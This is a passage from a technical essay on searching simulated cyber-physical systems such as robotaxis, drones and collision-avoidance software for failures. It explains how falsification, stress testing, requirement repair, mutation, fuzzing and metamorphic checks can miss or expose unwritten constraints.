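A trace can violate both the written requirement and an unwritten constraint. The three-line argument doesn't cover such a trace, because the trace has negative robustness and the search reports it. Suppose the taxi is standing on the rails when the cyclist passes at 0.7 metres. The robustness is −0.3, and an engineer who opens the replay to look at the cyclist can also see that the taxi is on the rails.

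Real test runs contain overlaps like this. Sun and colleagues found 173 tests in which Apollo both broke a traffic law and had an accident. Someone who had found those tests by searching only for accidents could have seen Apollo rush a yellow light just before a crash, but would have learnt nothing about turn signals, because no trace combined a turn-signal violation with an accident. Overlap is likely when the two rules concern related behaviour, but may be absent otherwise.

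The amount of overlap needed is quite small. Suppose that 10% of the robotaxi's counterexamples also break the crossing rule. One counterexample has a 90% chance of not breaking it. For 20 independent counterexamples, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

So a person who reads 20 of them has an 88% chance of seeing at least one that contains the unwritten violation. With an overlap of 1%, the chance falls to 18%.

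The person must still notice the stop on the rails, and she is watching the replay because of the cyclist. If she notices such a stop half the time, her chance of spotting at least one falls from 88% to 64%.

The counterexamples also need to be independent. An optimiser that has found one can easily produce 19 more by shifting the cyclist's start by a tenth of a second each time. All 20 would show the same stretch of road, so reading them would be little better than reading one. Tools such as ATheNA return one counterexample per search, so an engineer who wants 20 different ones has to run 20 searches, preferably from different starting points.

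### Hand-written guidance

Engineers know more than they write in the specification, and some tools let them use that knowledge to guide the search. ATheNA combines two scores:

$$f = p\,f_a + (1-p)\,f_m$$

Here $f_a$ is the robustness the tool computes from the requirement, $f_m$ is a function an engineer writes by hand, and $p$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. For the transmission's speed limit, one possible $f_m$ is the average brake value minus the average throttle value. Minimising it pushes the search towards full throttle and no braking, where the car is most likely to go too fast.

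Formica and colleagues tested this on 39 problems, which they created by varying the allowed inputs for seven models and 27 requirements from the 2021 ARCH competition. They ran each problem 50 times at each of seven values of $p$, with at most 300 simulations per run. With equal weights, the share of runs that found a violation was on average 7.9 percentage points higher than with robustness alone, and 8.1 points higher than with the hand-written function alone. With the best $p$ for each problem, the gains were 11.9 and 12.1 points. These larger gains overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers picked each $p$ after seeing the results of the same runs.

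Results varied widely between problems. On one version of the speed-limit problem, success rose from 18% to 78%. On one of the five-car requirements, neither score found a violation alone, while the equal mixture did so in three of 50 runs, which is weak evidence that it finds failures the others cannot. Two undergraduates with only a short description of each model took about six minutes to write each function by hand, and for five of six requirements at least one of them wrote a function that led to a violation.

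All of these were violations of written requirements, because ATheNA's implementation stops only when $f_a$ is negative. Suppose an engineer suspects that the crossing causes problems and writes an $f_m$ that gives low scores to stopping on it. A stop on the rails might score $f_a = +0.2$ on a rescaled range and $f_m = -0.8$. With equal weights the combined score is −0.3, so the optimiser will produce more runs like it. But the tool will not report any of them, because $f_a$ is still positive.

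In one of the paper's case studies, a mechanical ventilator, the requirement limited airway pressure to 30 centimetres of water and lung volume to 6 litres. The hand-written function favoured patients with a fever whose own breathing effort drops suddenly. After eight simulations, the tool found a run in which the pressure reached 34.3. The function helped the tool find this run, but the run counted as a failure because the requirement included a pressure limit. If the engineers had specified only the volume limit, the same run would have passed as long as the volume stayed in range, even though such pressure can injure the lungs.

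Engineers who guide the search by hand therefore widen it by writing down part of the missing knowledge. An engineer who can describe a stop on the crossing precisely enough to reward it could almost as easily write a rule against it. Vaguer guidance, such as "try dense traffic near junctions", may be more useful for discovery because it can lead to violations the engineer had not thought of.

### Guidance from human labels

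People can also guide a search by judging examples instead of writing a function. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) tested a simulated car driven by a neural network on a three-lane motorway. The search controlled the eight nearest vehicles, each of which could change lane left or right, accelerate, brake or carry on at each step. The search method, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to find sequences of actions that end in failure, here a collision.

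People first labelled moments from earlier runs as dangerous or not. The researchers then trained a second network to predict the labels. They passed each new state through it several times and recorded the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of its predictions. Until the run ended, the search received a reward at each step of

$$(1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h$$

where $h$ is a simple measure based on the distance to the car ahead, and $\beta$ puts the two terms on a similar scale. When the network's predictions agree, the human labels dominate the reward. When they vary, the distance measure counts for more.

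Du and Driggs-Campbell judged the results by a separate published set of rules about safe distances, which was not part of the reward or the definition of failure. In both starting arrangements, the median share of moments that broke those rules was higher with the human labels than with the distance measure alone. In one arrangement, it rose from 21% to 32%.

This is good evidence that human judgement can lead a search to more violations of a rule that nobody gave it. Here, the safe-distance rules stood in for an unwritten constraint. However, the search still reported only runs that ended in a collision, so every violation it found coincided with one. The researchers could count these violations because they had a formula for them.

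The labels are also limited by what the network can represent. Its inputs were the actions of the car and its neighbours and the positions and speeds of the five closest vehicles, with no entry for the type of road. If the robotaxi company used the same inputs, the network could not distinguish stops on the rails from ordinary stops at the same spacing, even if staff labelled every stop on the rails as dangerous.

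### Several requirements at once

A company with a longer list of requirements can search against all of them together. The usual method joins them with "and", so the score is the lowest robustness of any requirement. Peltomäki and Porres (2022), in *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks*, discuss how requirements on different scales can hide one another under this method. Suppose an engine is 400 revolutions per minute below its limit while the car is 6 mph below its own. The combined score is 6. If the engine's margin then shrinks to 100, the score is still 6, so it gives the optimiser no information that the engine is closer to failing.

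Their remedy is to keep the scores separate and train one test generator for each requirement. To save effort, the algorithm eventually trains only one generator at a time. They argue that if any requirement can be broken, one of them is the easiest to break, and the search should concentrate on that one. This suits someone who wants a single failure quickly, but it narrows the range of behaviour the search explores. Sun and colleagues' search instead stops looking for each way of breaking the law once it has found an example, and spends its remaining runs on the others.

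Winsten and Porres (2025), in *Unified Search for Multi-Requirement Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, evaluate all requirements in every run instead of testing them one after another. They report a high success rate with few simulations on the 2024 ARCH competition benchmarks. Such methods change which traces a search reaches and make better use of each one, but the three-line argument holds for any number of requirements. If the company adds a rule about the crossing, the search can flag stops on the rails, but only because that rule is now written. It still can't flag violations of rules missing from the list.

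A company that tries to lengthen the list automatically from an existing document is unlikely to find the rules that the document omits. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports an experiment on ordinary software in which a language model derived test rules from a programming ticket, a short written request for a piece of code. The model's rules caught 47% of the bugs that human-written rules caught. The model paraphrased what the ticket stated and missed error conditions that the ticket left out. With a different prompt, it listed more of these conditions but did not reliably get them right.

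### What remains of the argument

Longer logs, better guidance or more requirements can help a company reach more violations, and coincident violations can bring some of them to a person's attention. But none of these replies lets a check against $W$ flag a trace that satisfies $W$, so something other than the written requirements has to single out such a trace.

A violation that the search reached but did not flag can still be found later in the stored runs, unlike one it never reached. Peltomäki and Porres point out that simulating a system is often slow, while computing the robustness of a finished trace is fast. So if someone at the robotaxi company later writes down the rule about the crossing, a computer can check all 1,500 stored runs against it without rerunning the simulations. This check would find the forgotten stop on the rails, provided the log recorded where the taxi was.

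## Using search to test the requirements themselves

The counterexamples can include a trace that violates the written requirement but would not alarm people, although they never include an alarming trace that satisfies it. Suppose the robotaxi is waiting at a red light when the cyclist rides up and stops 40 centimetres from its door. The gap requirement gives this run a robustness of −0.6, so the search reports a failure. The engineers watch the replay and see nothing wrong with the taxi's behaviour. The requirement is at fault because they forgot to make an exception for a taxi that is standing still when somebody else approaches it.

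### The most likely failure

Counterexamples of this sort are a known problem in adaptive stress testing, the method that Du and Driggs-Campbell guided with human labels. It looks for the most likely failure instead of any failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, describe the search as a Markov decision process. This is a standard model of decisions made one step at a time, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The search controls the surroundings and leaves the car to its own software. At each step it picks an action, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in the car's sensors. The simulator then returns the probability of that action and whether the run has reached a failure. If $E$ is the set of states that count as failures, the aim is to

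$$\text{maximise } P(s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_t \in E$$

A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, does the searching. Leaving out optional terms, the reward at each step is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run has reached a failure} \\ -\alpha - \beta d & \text{if time has run out without one} \\ \log P(a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

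Here $\alpha$ is a large penalty, and $\beta$ weights $d$, the final distance between the car and the pedestrian. Probabilities multiply along a run, so their logarithms add. For example, a failure reached through three steps with a probability of 0.5 each has a total reward of $3 \ln 0.5 \approx -2.1$. A failure reached through two steps with a probability of 0.9 each and one with a probability of 0.01 has a total reward of about −4.8. A run without a failure receives a penalty of 10,000 or more. The algorithm therefore ranks any failure above none, and a likely failure above an unlikely one.

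Koren and colleagues also describe a test of collision-avoidance software for aircraft. A failure there means that two planes pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. (A variant of the method compares two such systems.)

The probability term should exclude the most absurd scenarios, but a likely failure isn't necessarily the car's fault. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the method tends to return failures that the car could not have avoided, and to return the same type repeatedly. In one of their experiments, two cars approached a crosswalk while two pedestrians tried to cross. The researchers counted a failure when the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. They asked for 25 failures, and in all 25 the lead car stopped well short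 of the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to the car.

The set-up helps explain this result. The search could accelerate the pedestrians in any direction, and it received a higher reward when a run ended with a pedestrian close to the car. Once a competent car has stopped, the search can cause a failure only by moving a pedestrian into it. As a system improves, it avoids more of the avoidable collisions, so unavoidable ones should make up a growing share of the counterexamples.

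### Two changes to the reward

Corso and colleagues dealt with unavoidable failures by building an account of blame into the reward. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of driving rules that determines when two road users are dangerously close and how each must then respond. With the values they chose, which include a reaction time of zero, the safe distance behind someone travelling in the same direction is

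$$d = \frac{v_1^2 - v_2^2}{2 \times 0.7g}$$

or zero if that is negative, where $v_1$ is the speed of the car behind, $v_2$ the speed of whoever is in front and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. A car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle needs about 7.3 metres. If it gets closer and there is too little room to the side as well, it has to brake hard, and each moment at which it fails to respond as the rules demand counts as improper. Under the new reward, a collision counted as a failure only if the share of improper moments exceeded a threshold.

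The experiment involved one car and one pedestrian. Under the original reward, the car was not to blame in the most common type of collision. In one example, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. Under the new reward, every collision included some improper behaviour, and in most of them the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these, sensor noise led the car to drive straight at a pedestrian without stopping. The improvement comes partly from the setup, because the new reward defines failure by the same rules used to measure the result.

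To reduce repetition, the search was given a bonus for failures unlike those already found, with difference measured by the average distance between the paths the road users took. With the bonus, the two-car search still returned 15 failures of the old type, which nobody would blame on the cars. But it also returned ten that revealed something about the cars. In four of these the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the second car followed too closely.

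In both cases the researchers judged the search results unhelpful and supplied what was missing. The search had flagged the traces, but the researchers had to recognise for themselves that the definition of failure was too broad.

### An exception or an assumption

With the cyclist at the red light, the specification forbids something that people accept. This is an unwritten permission, the reverse of an unwritten constraint. It is easier to find because the trace has negative robustness, which brings it to somebody's attention.

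The robotaxi company can correct its requirement in two ways. It can write an exception, so that the rule applies only while the taxi is moving:

$$G_{[0,60]}(\text{speed} > 0 \rightarrow \text{gap} > 1)$$

The company can instead keep the rule and write down the assumption that nobody comes within a metre of a stationary taxi. The search then leaves out every input where someone does, so the company will never simulate what the taxi does next, such as whether it sets off with the cyclist's hand still on the door. The exception keeps these runs, and the new formula would flag a taxi that set off this way. But the exception may also excuse bad driving. If the taxi brakes to a halt for no reason and the cyclist behind runs into it, the taxi may satisfy the new formula throughout.

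Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020), in *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, present an algorithm that looks for assumptions automatically. The user supplies a requirement on the system's outputs, and the algorithm looks for an STL formula about the inputs that is enough to ensure it:

1. It simulates a random sample of inputs and labels each one good or bad according to whether the output meets the requirement.
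2. It goes through formula templates, shortest first, and uses a decision tree to fill in the numbers that best separate good inputs from bad.
3. When a formula is accurate enough, a falsification tool looks for an input that satisfies the formula and still leads to a violation.
4. If the tool finds one, the algorithm adds it to the bad inputs and continues. If not, it returns the formula.

The automatic transmission was required to keep engine speed at or below 4,500 revolutions per minute and road speed at or below 120 mph. From 300 throttle curves, the algorithm learnt that the throttle should stay below about 40.4 between times 240 and 480. This rule correctly classified 98% of another 300 curves.

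In a second case, a fuel controller was supposed to keep the ratio of air to fuel within 10% of its nominal value. The algorithm found that, to meet this requirement, the throttle angle had to stay below about 61.2 degrees. At high throttle angles the controller switches to a "power mode", in which its designers allow a lower ratio. The algorithm therefore recovered a real exception using only labelled runs, although the designers already knew about it.

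The algorithm can also return a condition that is stricter than necessary. Mohammadinejad and colleagues built an artificial oscillator that misbehaves if its second input turns negative within three seconds of the first. The learnt formula required five seconds. They suggest that the training runs may have included no case between three and five seconds. The falsification step could not correct this because it searches only for bad inputs that the formula allows, not good inputs that it excludes.

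Even an accurate formula shows only when the requirement holds, not whether the company may rely on those conditions. On the robotaxi's runs, the algorithm might return "nobody approaches a stationary taxi" or "no cyclist rides faster than 4 metres per second". The company could reasonably excuse the taxi if someone approaches it while it is stationary. But a taxi that needs the second condition is dangerous to ordinary cyclists, and writing that condition into the specification as an assumption would hide the defect. An engineer who knows how people ride can tell the two apart, but the good and bad labels do not contain that knowledge.

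### A requirement that meant two things

Engineers can also find a faulty requirement when two ways of checking it disagree. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, studied a humanoid robot that hands a table leg to a person. The robot should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling. One requirement was that the robot shall hand over the object if the human is ready.

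In simulation, the robot passed this check in all 446 runs where it applied. In experiments with ten volunteers, it passed in 88 of 98. In the other ten runs, the volunteer was ready but the robot's sensors missed the pull or lost track of the hand.

The cause was how the researchers had translated the requirement. In the simulator's checking program, they had replaced "the human is ready" with "the sensors are OK", so the program tested whether the robot followed its sensor readings. In the laboratory, people judged the volunteer's readiness from observation and video. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the requirement was about the world, but the program checked a condition at the machine's boundary. The two are equivalent only if the sensors are always right, an assumption nobody had written into the check.

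The same mistake distorted the results for the opposite requirement, that the robot must not hand over the object if the human is not ready. The simulation recorded 53 passes out of 53. But the simulated human was ready in all 500 runs, so this requirement should never have applied. The study lists 32 missed pulls and 21 missed hand positions, which add up to 53, so the program seems to have counted the robot's sensor failures as successes.

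Webster and colleagues found another gap by watching early simulations, in which the robot sometimes dropped the leg before the handover began. They had not considered this possibility, and their original check for a successful handover began only once the sensors were OK. They rewrote the check to begin when the robot grasps the object, and 80 handovers succeeded in the next 100 simulations.

Unlike in the example of the cyclist at the red light, these defects made the checks too lenient. A falsification search against the simulator's version of the handover requirement would not have reported a missed pull as a violation. The laboratory tests exposed the error because they used a different oracle, a person who could see whether the volunteer was ready.

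### Repairing a requirement automatically

Once engineers decide that a requirement is wrong, a program can propose replacements. *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (Babikian, Di Sandro and colleagues, 2026) describes one for requirements tables, in which each rule pairs a condition with a consequence. The program takes a set of traces and a rule that some of them violate, and returns rules that all of them satisfy.

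That alone would be too easy, since "engine speed equals engine speed" fits any trace. The program therefore scores each candidate on three further points:

- whether it is a real restriction that compares like with like, and not, say, engine speed with throttle position;
- how few edits separate it from the original;
- how closely it fits the traces, so that a limit of 4,750 beats one of 46,500.

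The search uses a genetic algorithm that starts with the original rule and nine random ones, then recombines and mutates them for ten generations, keeping the rules with the best trade-offs.

One of their examples is a transmission rule that limits engine speed to 4,650 revolutions per minute while throttle and brake are within their normal ranges. In one trace, the engine reaches about 4,765. One possible repair raises the limit to 4,800. Another keeps the limit but suspends the rule once the throttle has stayed above 96.3 for 2.56 seconds. The first changes what the engineers require of the engine, while the second in effect assumes that drivers don't hold the pedal down for long. Both repairs are consistent with the trace, so it can't be used to choose between them.

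Babikian and colleagues tested seven versions of the program on 12 requirements from six models, with 100 traces per model. The most productive version generated 972 candidates. Of these, 557 fitted all the traces, and 267 of those also passed the test for being a real restriction. An expert examined the ten best-ranked candidates for each model under two rankings and found at least four useful ones in every set of ten.

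However, the standard for "useful" was low. The expert rejected rules that were always true and rules that confined a variable to a single value. One repair the expert accepted changed a limit on engine speed during the first ten seconds. The program replaced "time is at most 10" with "brake is at most 10", so the rule applied at any time, but only under light braking. The new rule fits the recorded behaviour, but it is hard to see why anyone would want it as a requirement.

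The program also cannot determine whether the requirement or the system is at fault. Babikian and colleagues say engineers must settle this beforehand, for example by finding in the project's history that somebody deliberately replaced a component. In their experiment, two of the six models originally had no failures, so the researchers used faulty versions from an earlier study. The program then produced rules that those faulty models satisfy. If the robotaxi passes a cyclist at 0.7 metres, the same procedure could lower the required gap to 0.69, and whoever accepts the new rule is deciding that 0.69 metres is enough. Used this way, repair comes close to mining rules from whatever the system does.

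### Breaking the system on purpose

Exceptions and repairs begin with a requirement that fails. Engineers can also look for gaps in a specification when every requirement passes, by changing the system and checking whether any requirement then fails.

The idea comes from hardware verification. In *Have I Written Enough Properties?* (1999), Sagi Katz, Orna Grumberg and Danny Geist compared a circuit design with the most permissive model that its written properties allow. If the permissive model can do something the design never does, a property may be missing. Yatin Hoskote and colleagues proposed a more direct test the same year, and Hana Chockler, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended it in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* (2001). The test is to alter a small part of the design, such as the value of one signal in one state, and check the properties again. If they all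 still hold, none of them depends on that part. Software testers call an altered version a mutant. The share of mutants that make at least one property fail is a measure of how much of the system's behaviour the specification covers.

Such a test might produce the following results for the robotaxi, whose only requirement is the 1-metre gap. The engineers make six changes to the taxi, one at a time, and run the falsification search on each altered version.

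| Change to the taxi | Gap requirement | The engineers' view |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes half a second later | Fails, smallest gap 0.6 metres | Dangerous |
| Never signals before turning | Passes | Illegal |
| Waits ten seconds on the railway crossing | Passes | Dangerous |
| Never leaves the kerb | Passes | Useless |
| Takes a parallel street of the same length | Passes | Harmless |
| Slows more gently for red lights | Passes | An improvement |

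One of the six mutants fails the requirement. The other five pass even though they change signals, stopping places, progress, route or comfort, so the specification leaves these open. The engineers now have a list of behaviours, including the wait on the crossing, that could change without any test failing. An ordinary search would not provide this list.

But the middle column, which a program can fill in, is the same for all five, so it doesn't distinguish the dangerous wait from the gentler braking. People fill in the right-hand column. Some freedom in a specification is intentional, so that engineers can change the route or improve the braking without rewriting the requirements.

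For the same reason, a perfect coverage score is a poor target. If the company adds a requirement that the taxi get within 5 metres of its destination, the taxi that never leaves the kerb fails, and coverage rises from one in six to two in six. The company could reach six in six with a single rule that the taxi must behave exactly as the current version does. That rule would forbid the gentler braking and make every existing fault compulsory, including any stop on the rails that the current version makes.

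The experiment by Babikian and colleagues suggests how little a single requirement may cover. One of their deliberately faulty models, which calculates rotations in space, had five requirements, and at least 1,000 random tests violated only one of them. Babikian and colleagues note that requirements with no violations may be hard to falsify, or the fault may not affect them. If the fault does not affect the other four, a company that had written only those four would have had no warning of it.

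This uncertainty arises in any check that relies on simulation. A mutant may pass a falsification search because no requirement covers the change or because the search was too weak to find a violation. Hardware verifiers can often avoid this problem by using a model checker, which examines every possible run of a finite model, so a property that passes after a mutation does hold in the altered design. A thorough falsification search is also slow. With 100 mutants, 1,500 runs each and a minute per run, the company would need about 104 days on one computer.

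The results also depend on which changes people think to make. Most mutation tools make small edits to what already exists, such as altering a number or deleting a step. If the taxi's software has no rule about railway crossings, no tool can delete one. The engineers could instead make the taxi wait for ten seconds at each of 60 points along its route, even if they had no idea where waiting would matter. All 60 mutants might well keep their distance from other road users and pass. Somebody reading the list would still have to know that point 37 is on an active railway line to notice the problem.

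## Checks that need no written specification

Some checks need no requirement written for the particular system because they rely on a norm that applies to many systems. For example, a tester can treat a crash as a failure without a written requirement that the program shall not crash. Other checks compare two runs of one system, or two systems that do the same job, and treat an unexpected disagreement as a possible fault. All of these checks can flag behaviour that no requirement mentions, but each can flag only violations of the norm built into it.

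### What no program should do

A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or deliberately damaged inputs, such as a photograph with some of its bytes changed, and checks for a few kinds of failure. It needs no description of what the program is for, since a photo viewer and a tax calculator should both handle a corrupt file without crashing. Barr and colleagues call this kind of check an implicit oracle. A software testing lecture from the New Jersey Institute of Technology defines an implicit oracle as one tied to the programming language or the machine instead of the meaning of the particular program.

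Fuzzers usually look for crashes, hangs and memory errors. In a crash, the program stops abruptly, often because it attempted something the processor forbids. In a hang, it gives no answer within the tester's time limit. In a memory error, it reads or writes outside the space set aside for a piece of data. Memory errors often have no visible effect. The Heartbleed flaw, which became public in 2014, let outsiders read passwords and keys from the memory of web servers while the servers kept working normally. Testers therefore often run the program with a tool that checks every memory access and stops the program at the first bad one.

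A fuzzer can find a violation and flag it as wrong with no person involved until afterwards, because people stated the norm once, for all programs. Such a norm has to be very general, so a fuzzer will never flag a tax calculator for charging everyone double.

Even norms this general have exceptions. A robotaxi's control software should loop for as long as the taxi is running, and a program may shut itself down on purpose when its data is corrupt. The NJIT lecture lists sending users' data to outsiders among the things programs definitely shouldn't do, but a backup program sends data elsewhere with its users' permission, so a check would need to know what the users agreed to.

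### What no car should do

A processor detects many bad memory accesses by itself. Simulated driving has no real equivalent, because no position in a simulated street is wrong until someone defines a boundary. Testers usually check for collisions and lane departures instead. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes going out of bounds as a widely used criterion for passing or failing simulated cars.

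While both substitutes look for too little caution, *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) looks for too much, meaning planning software that stops or gives up a manoeuvre for no good reason. The paper treats this as a security problem, because an attacker could exploit such software by leaving harmless-looking objects beside the road.

One of their examples comes from version 5.0 of Apollo. To decide whether a lane is blocked, the software measures the free width between obstacles on either side and subtracts a safety margin of 0.4 metres from each. Suppose two cardboard boxes stand just outside a lane 2.7 metres wide. The lane is empty, but the software calculates a free width of

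$$2.7 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1.9 \text{ metres}$$

Apollo sets the car's width to 2.11 metres by default, so it treats the lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the car stops and never moves again. A fuzzer's usual checks would not flag this, because the program runs normally and repeatedly computes a decision to stop. A collision check would not flag it either, because the car isn't touching anything.

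The property that Wan and colleagues wanted to test is simple to write:

$$\text{safe to drive} \rightarrow \text{not stop}$$

The difficulty is deciding when it is safe to drive. PlanFuzz, a tool by Wan and colleagues, avoids most hard cases by generating only scenes in which the answer should be clear. It uses rules called planning invariants. Each specifies a driving situation, limits on the surrounding objects, and what the car should continue to do. For example, if the car is following a lane and every stationary object is off the road, it should keep driving. Wan and colleagues based the invariants on common driving norms, including a rule in a driver's handbook that a vehicle should "never block the normal and reasonable movement of traffic".

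PlanFuzz then searches for a violation:

1. It takes a moment from a normal simulated drive and adds objects at random.
2. It moves any object that breaks the invariant's limits to the nearest permitted position.
3. It runs the planning software and measures how close the code came to an instruction that orders a stop.
4. It keeps the sets of objects that came closest, alters and recombines them, and tries again.

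The measurement in step 3 comes from inside the code. As a box moves towards the lane, the car's behaviour doesn't change until the car suddenly stops, so a score based on behaviour wouldn't change until then either. But the calculated free width shrinks steadily towards the width of the car, and PlanFuzz can follow that number.

The tool found nine flaws in two versions of Apollo and one of Autoware, another open-source driving system. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently. The ninth could cause an emergency stop. At a four-way stop, for instance, Apollo counted any bicycle within 5 metres of a lane as waiting its turn, so two parked bicycles could keep the car there forever. In a simulation of Autoware, the car stopped about 10 metres short of two boxes beside an empty road and was still there half an hour later.

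Wan and colleagues also ran a conventional fuzzer on the seven starting scenes where PlanFuzz had found the flaws. In ten 24-hour runs per scene, it found none of the nine flaws, while PlanFuzz needed 46 seconds on average. Because the comparison replaced PlanFuzz's input generation, it mainly shows that unguided changes to a scene seldom produce a needless stop. A fuzzer that checked only for crashes would also miss such a stop if it produced one.

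The invariants describe driving in general, so the researchers could apply them to different planners. An author who knew the code well prepared it in less than an hour. But people still wrote the invariants, and their choices settle some questions that drivers disagree about. In one of the nine flaws, Apollo stops at a junction for a pedestrian standing still beside the road. Stopping there forever is plainly wrong, but careful drivers might disagree about how long to wait for someone who may be about to cross.

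Wan and colleagues checked their findings by hand and reported no false alarms. They attribute one flaw to a probable programming error and the other eight to excessive caution. They consider those eight hard to fix because the developers may have needed the margins for safety. PlanFuzz therefore shows that a margin has a drawback, but someone still has to decide how much caution is justified.

If a box beside the road made the robotaxi stop on an empty railway crossing, the same approach would flag the stop. It would miss the stop behind a queue of traffic, because the van ahead makes the condition "safe to drive" false. The invariant therefore permits the stop, and nobody wrote another one about where a car may wait.

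### Two runs that should match

A tester may not know the right answer to any single test but still know how two answers should be related. Suppose a program computes sines and returns 0.644 for an input of 0.7. Without another calculator, the tester can't tell whether this is right. But $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$, so the program should return the same value for an input of about 2.44. If it doesn't, at least one of the answers is wrong. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. The test still passes if the program makes every sine 10% too large, because both answers contain the same error.

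Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing CPS With Design Assumptions-Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming*, applied the idea to the software that makes a machine follow a desired course ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems). Requirements for such software usually cover a few simple commands. If a drone is told to rise one metre and stay there, engineers may limit how far it overshoots and how far from the target it settles. Neither limit has a clear meaning when the target keeps moving. Engineers can still measure the control error, the average distance between the desired and actual positions, but two different flights can have the same average. In one of the paper's examples, two versions of a drone's altitude control had identical errors of 0.23 on a varying command, although one of them never settled at the right height when told to move to a fixed height.

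The researchers took their relations from the mathematics that control engineers use. Many controllers rest on the assumption that the machine is linear and doesn't change over time. Write $G[r]$ for the machine's response to a command $r$. Under that assumption:

- the response to two commands added together is the sum of the separate responses, $G[r_x + r_y] = G[r_x] + G[r_y]$;
- the response to a command multiplied by a constant is the original response multiplied by the same constant, $G[\alpha r] = \alpha G[r]$;
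- the response to a delayed command is the original response with the same delay.

Suppose a drone commanded to move 0.2 metres sideways briefly reaches 0.22 metres before settling. If the tester triples the command to 0.6 metres, the peak should also triple, to 0.66 metres. A peak of 0.80 metres would break this scaling relation by 0.14 metres, and the tester could detect this without a requirement about overshoot.

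Breaking a relation by itself is easy, since an absurdly violent command will do it. Mandrioli and colleagues wanted subtler cases, in which the machine still roughly follows its command. They gave each test the score

$$\frac{M}{b^{\,c(E - E_{\max})}}$$

where $M$ is the average distance between the predicted and actual responses, $E$ is the control error, $E_{\max}$ is the largest error they considered acceptable, and $b$ and $c$ are constants. A high score requires a large $M$, but the penalty grows exponentially with $E$. For the drone, they set $E_{\max}$ to 0.15 metres.

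A genetic search runs for 40 generations, looking for high scores. Each candidate is a recipe, such as "triple this small command, delay that one by two seconds, then add them". Applying the same recipe to the recorded responses to the small commands gives the predicted response, so checking a candidate takes only one further simulation, however many steps the recipe has.

Mandrioli and colleagues tested a small drone, a car engine's speed control and a light aircraft, comparing the search with 3,200 random recipes in each case. The drone's average deviation from prediction was 0.06 metres under random testing and 0.14 under the search, with an average control error of 0.16, slightly above the chosen limit. The engine's score averaged 1.84 under random testing and 19.77 under the search, and the aircraft's averaged 0.17 and 0.71.

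They also asked whether the deviation $M$ gives engineers information that the control error does not. Among tests within the error limit, the control error accounted for 48% of the variation in $M$ for the drone, 50% for the engine and 40% for the aircraft. These shares correspond to correlations of roughly 0.63 to 0.71, so their conclusion that the two measures are not correlated is too strong. Still, tests with similar control errors differed in how far they departed from the prediction.

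In one test, the engine's speed twice overshot the predicted curve, yet it was closer to the commanded speed than the prediction was. Judged by control error alone, the actual response would have looked better than the predicted one. The researchers called the overshoots failures because they would cause unwanted acceleration and wear in a car. In another test, the drone lost height while moving sideways. The researchers traced this to an interaction between its controllers, since tilting the drone to move it sideways reduces the upward push of its propellers.

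In these cases, the search reached the behaviour and the relation flagged it, but the researchers relied on their knowledge of engines and drones to judge it bad. They analysed only one high-scoring test per machine, so the study doesn't show how many of the flagged tests contained real faults. A broken relation means that the machine has left the conditions under which the design mathematics predicts its behaviour. Engineers sometimes want this, as when a speed limiter ignores part of a command.

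The relations also miss any fault that preserves them. A drone that always moves 10% too far satisfies all three. So does a drone that never leaves the ground, because zero responses remain zero when added together, multiplied or delayed. The control error would expose both faults, so the two measures work best together.

For the robotaxi, a tester might propose that if the queue ahead ends 20 metres further along, the taxi should stop 20 metres further along too. This relation is sensible on most streets but fails at a rail crossing, because it assumes that every stretch of road is equally good for stopping. The test would pass a dangerous taxi that always stops 3 metres behind the last car, even on the rails, and flag a safe one that waits before the crossing until there is room on the far side.

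### Two systems that should agree

Testers can also run two systems on the same inputs and look for differences, a method called differential testing. The norm is that systems built for the same job should behave alike. When one system is replacing the other, testers often require only that the new system not fail where the old one succeeds.

Airliners carry TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed if there is a danger of collision. In the 2010s, the US Federal Aviation Administration developed a successor, ACAS X, to reduce collision risk and unnecessary alerts. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, who were part of the team validating ACAS X, describe their tests of prototypes in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

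They adapted the search for the most likely failure to run two simulations in parallel, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS. Both started from the same positions and used the same random numbers to choose what the pilots did when they had no instruction to follow. A failure was a near mid-air collision, defined by the same distance limits as in the aircraft test that Koren and colleagues describe. Let $R$ be the reward for a failure, and $d_A$ and $d_T$ the distances by which the aircraft missed each other under ACAS X and TCAS. Apart from the terms that favour likely events, the rewards at the end of a run were as follows.

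| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Only ACAS X fails | $R + d_T$ |
| Only TCAS fails | $-R - d_A$ |
| Neither fails | $d_T - d_A$ |
| Both fail | $R - R = 0$ |

The search therefore favours encounters in which the new system fails and the old one keeps the aircraft well apart. An encounter in which both systems fail scores no higher than one in which the aircraft miss each other by the same distance under both systems.

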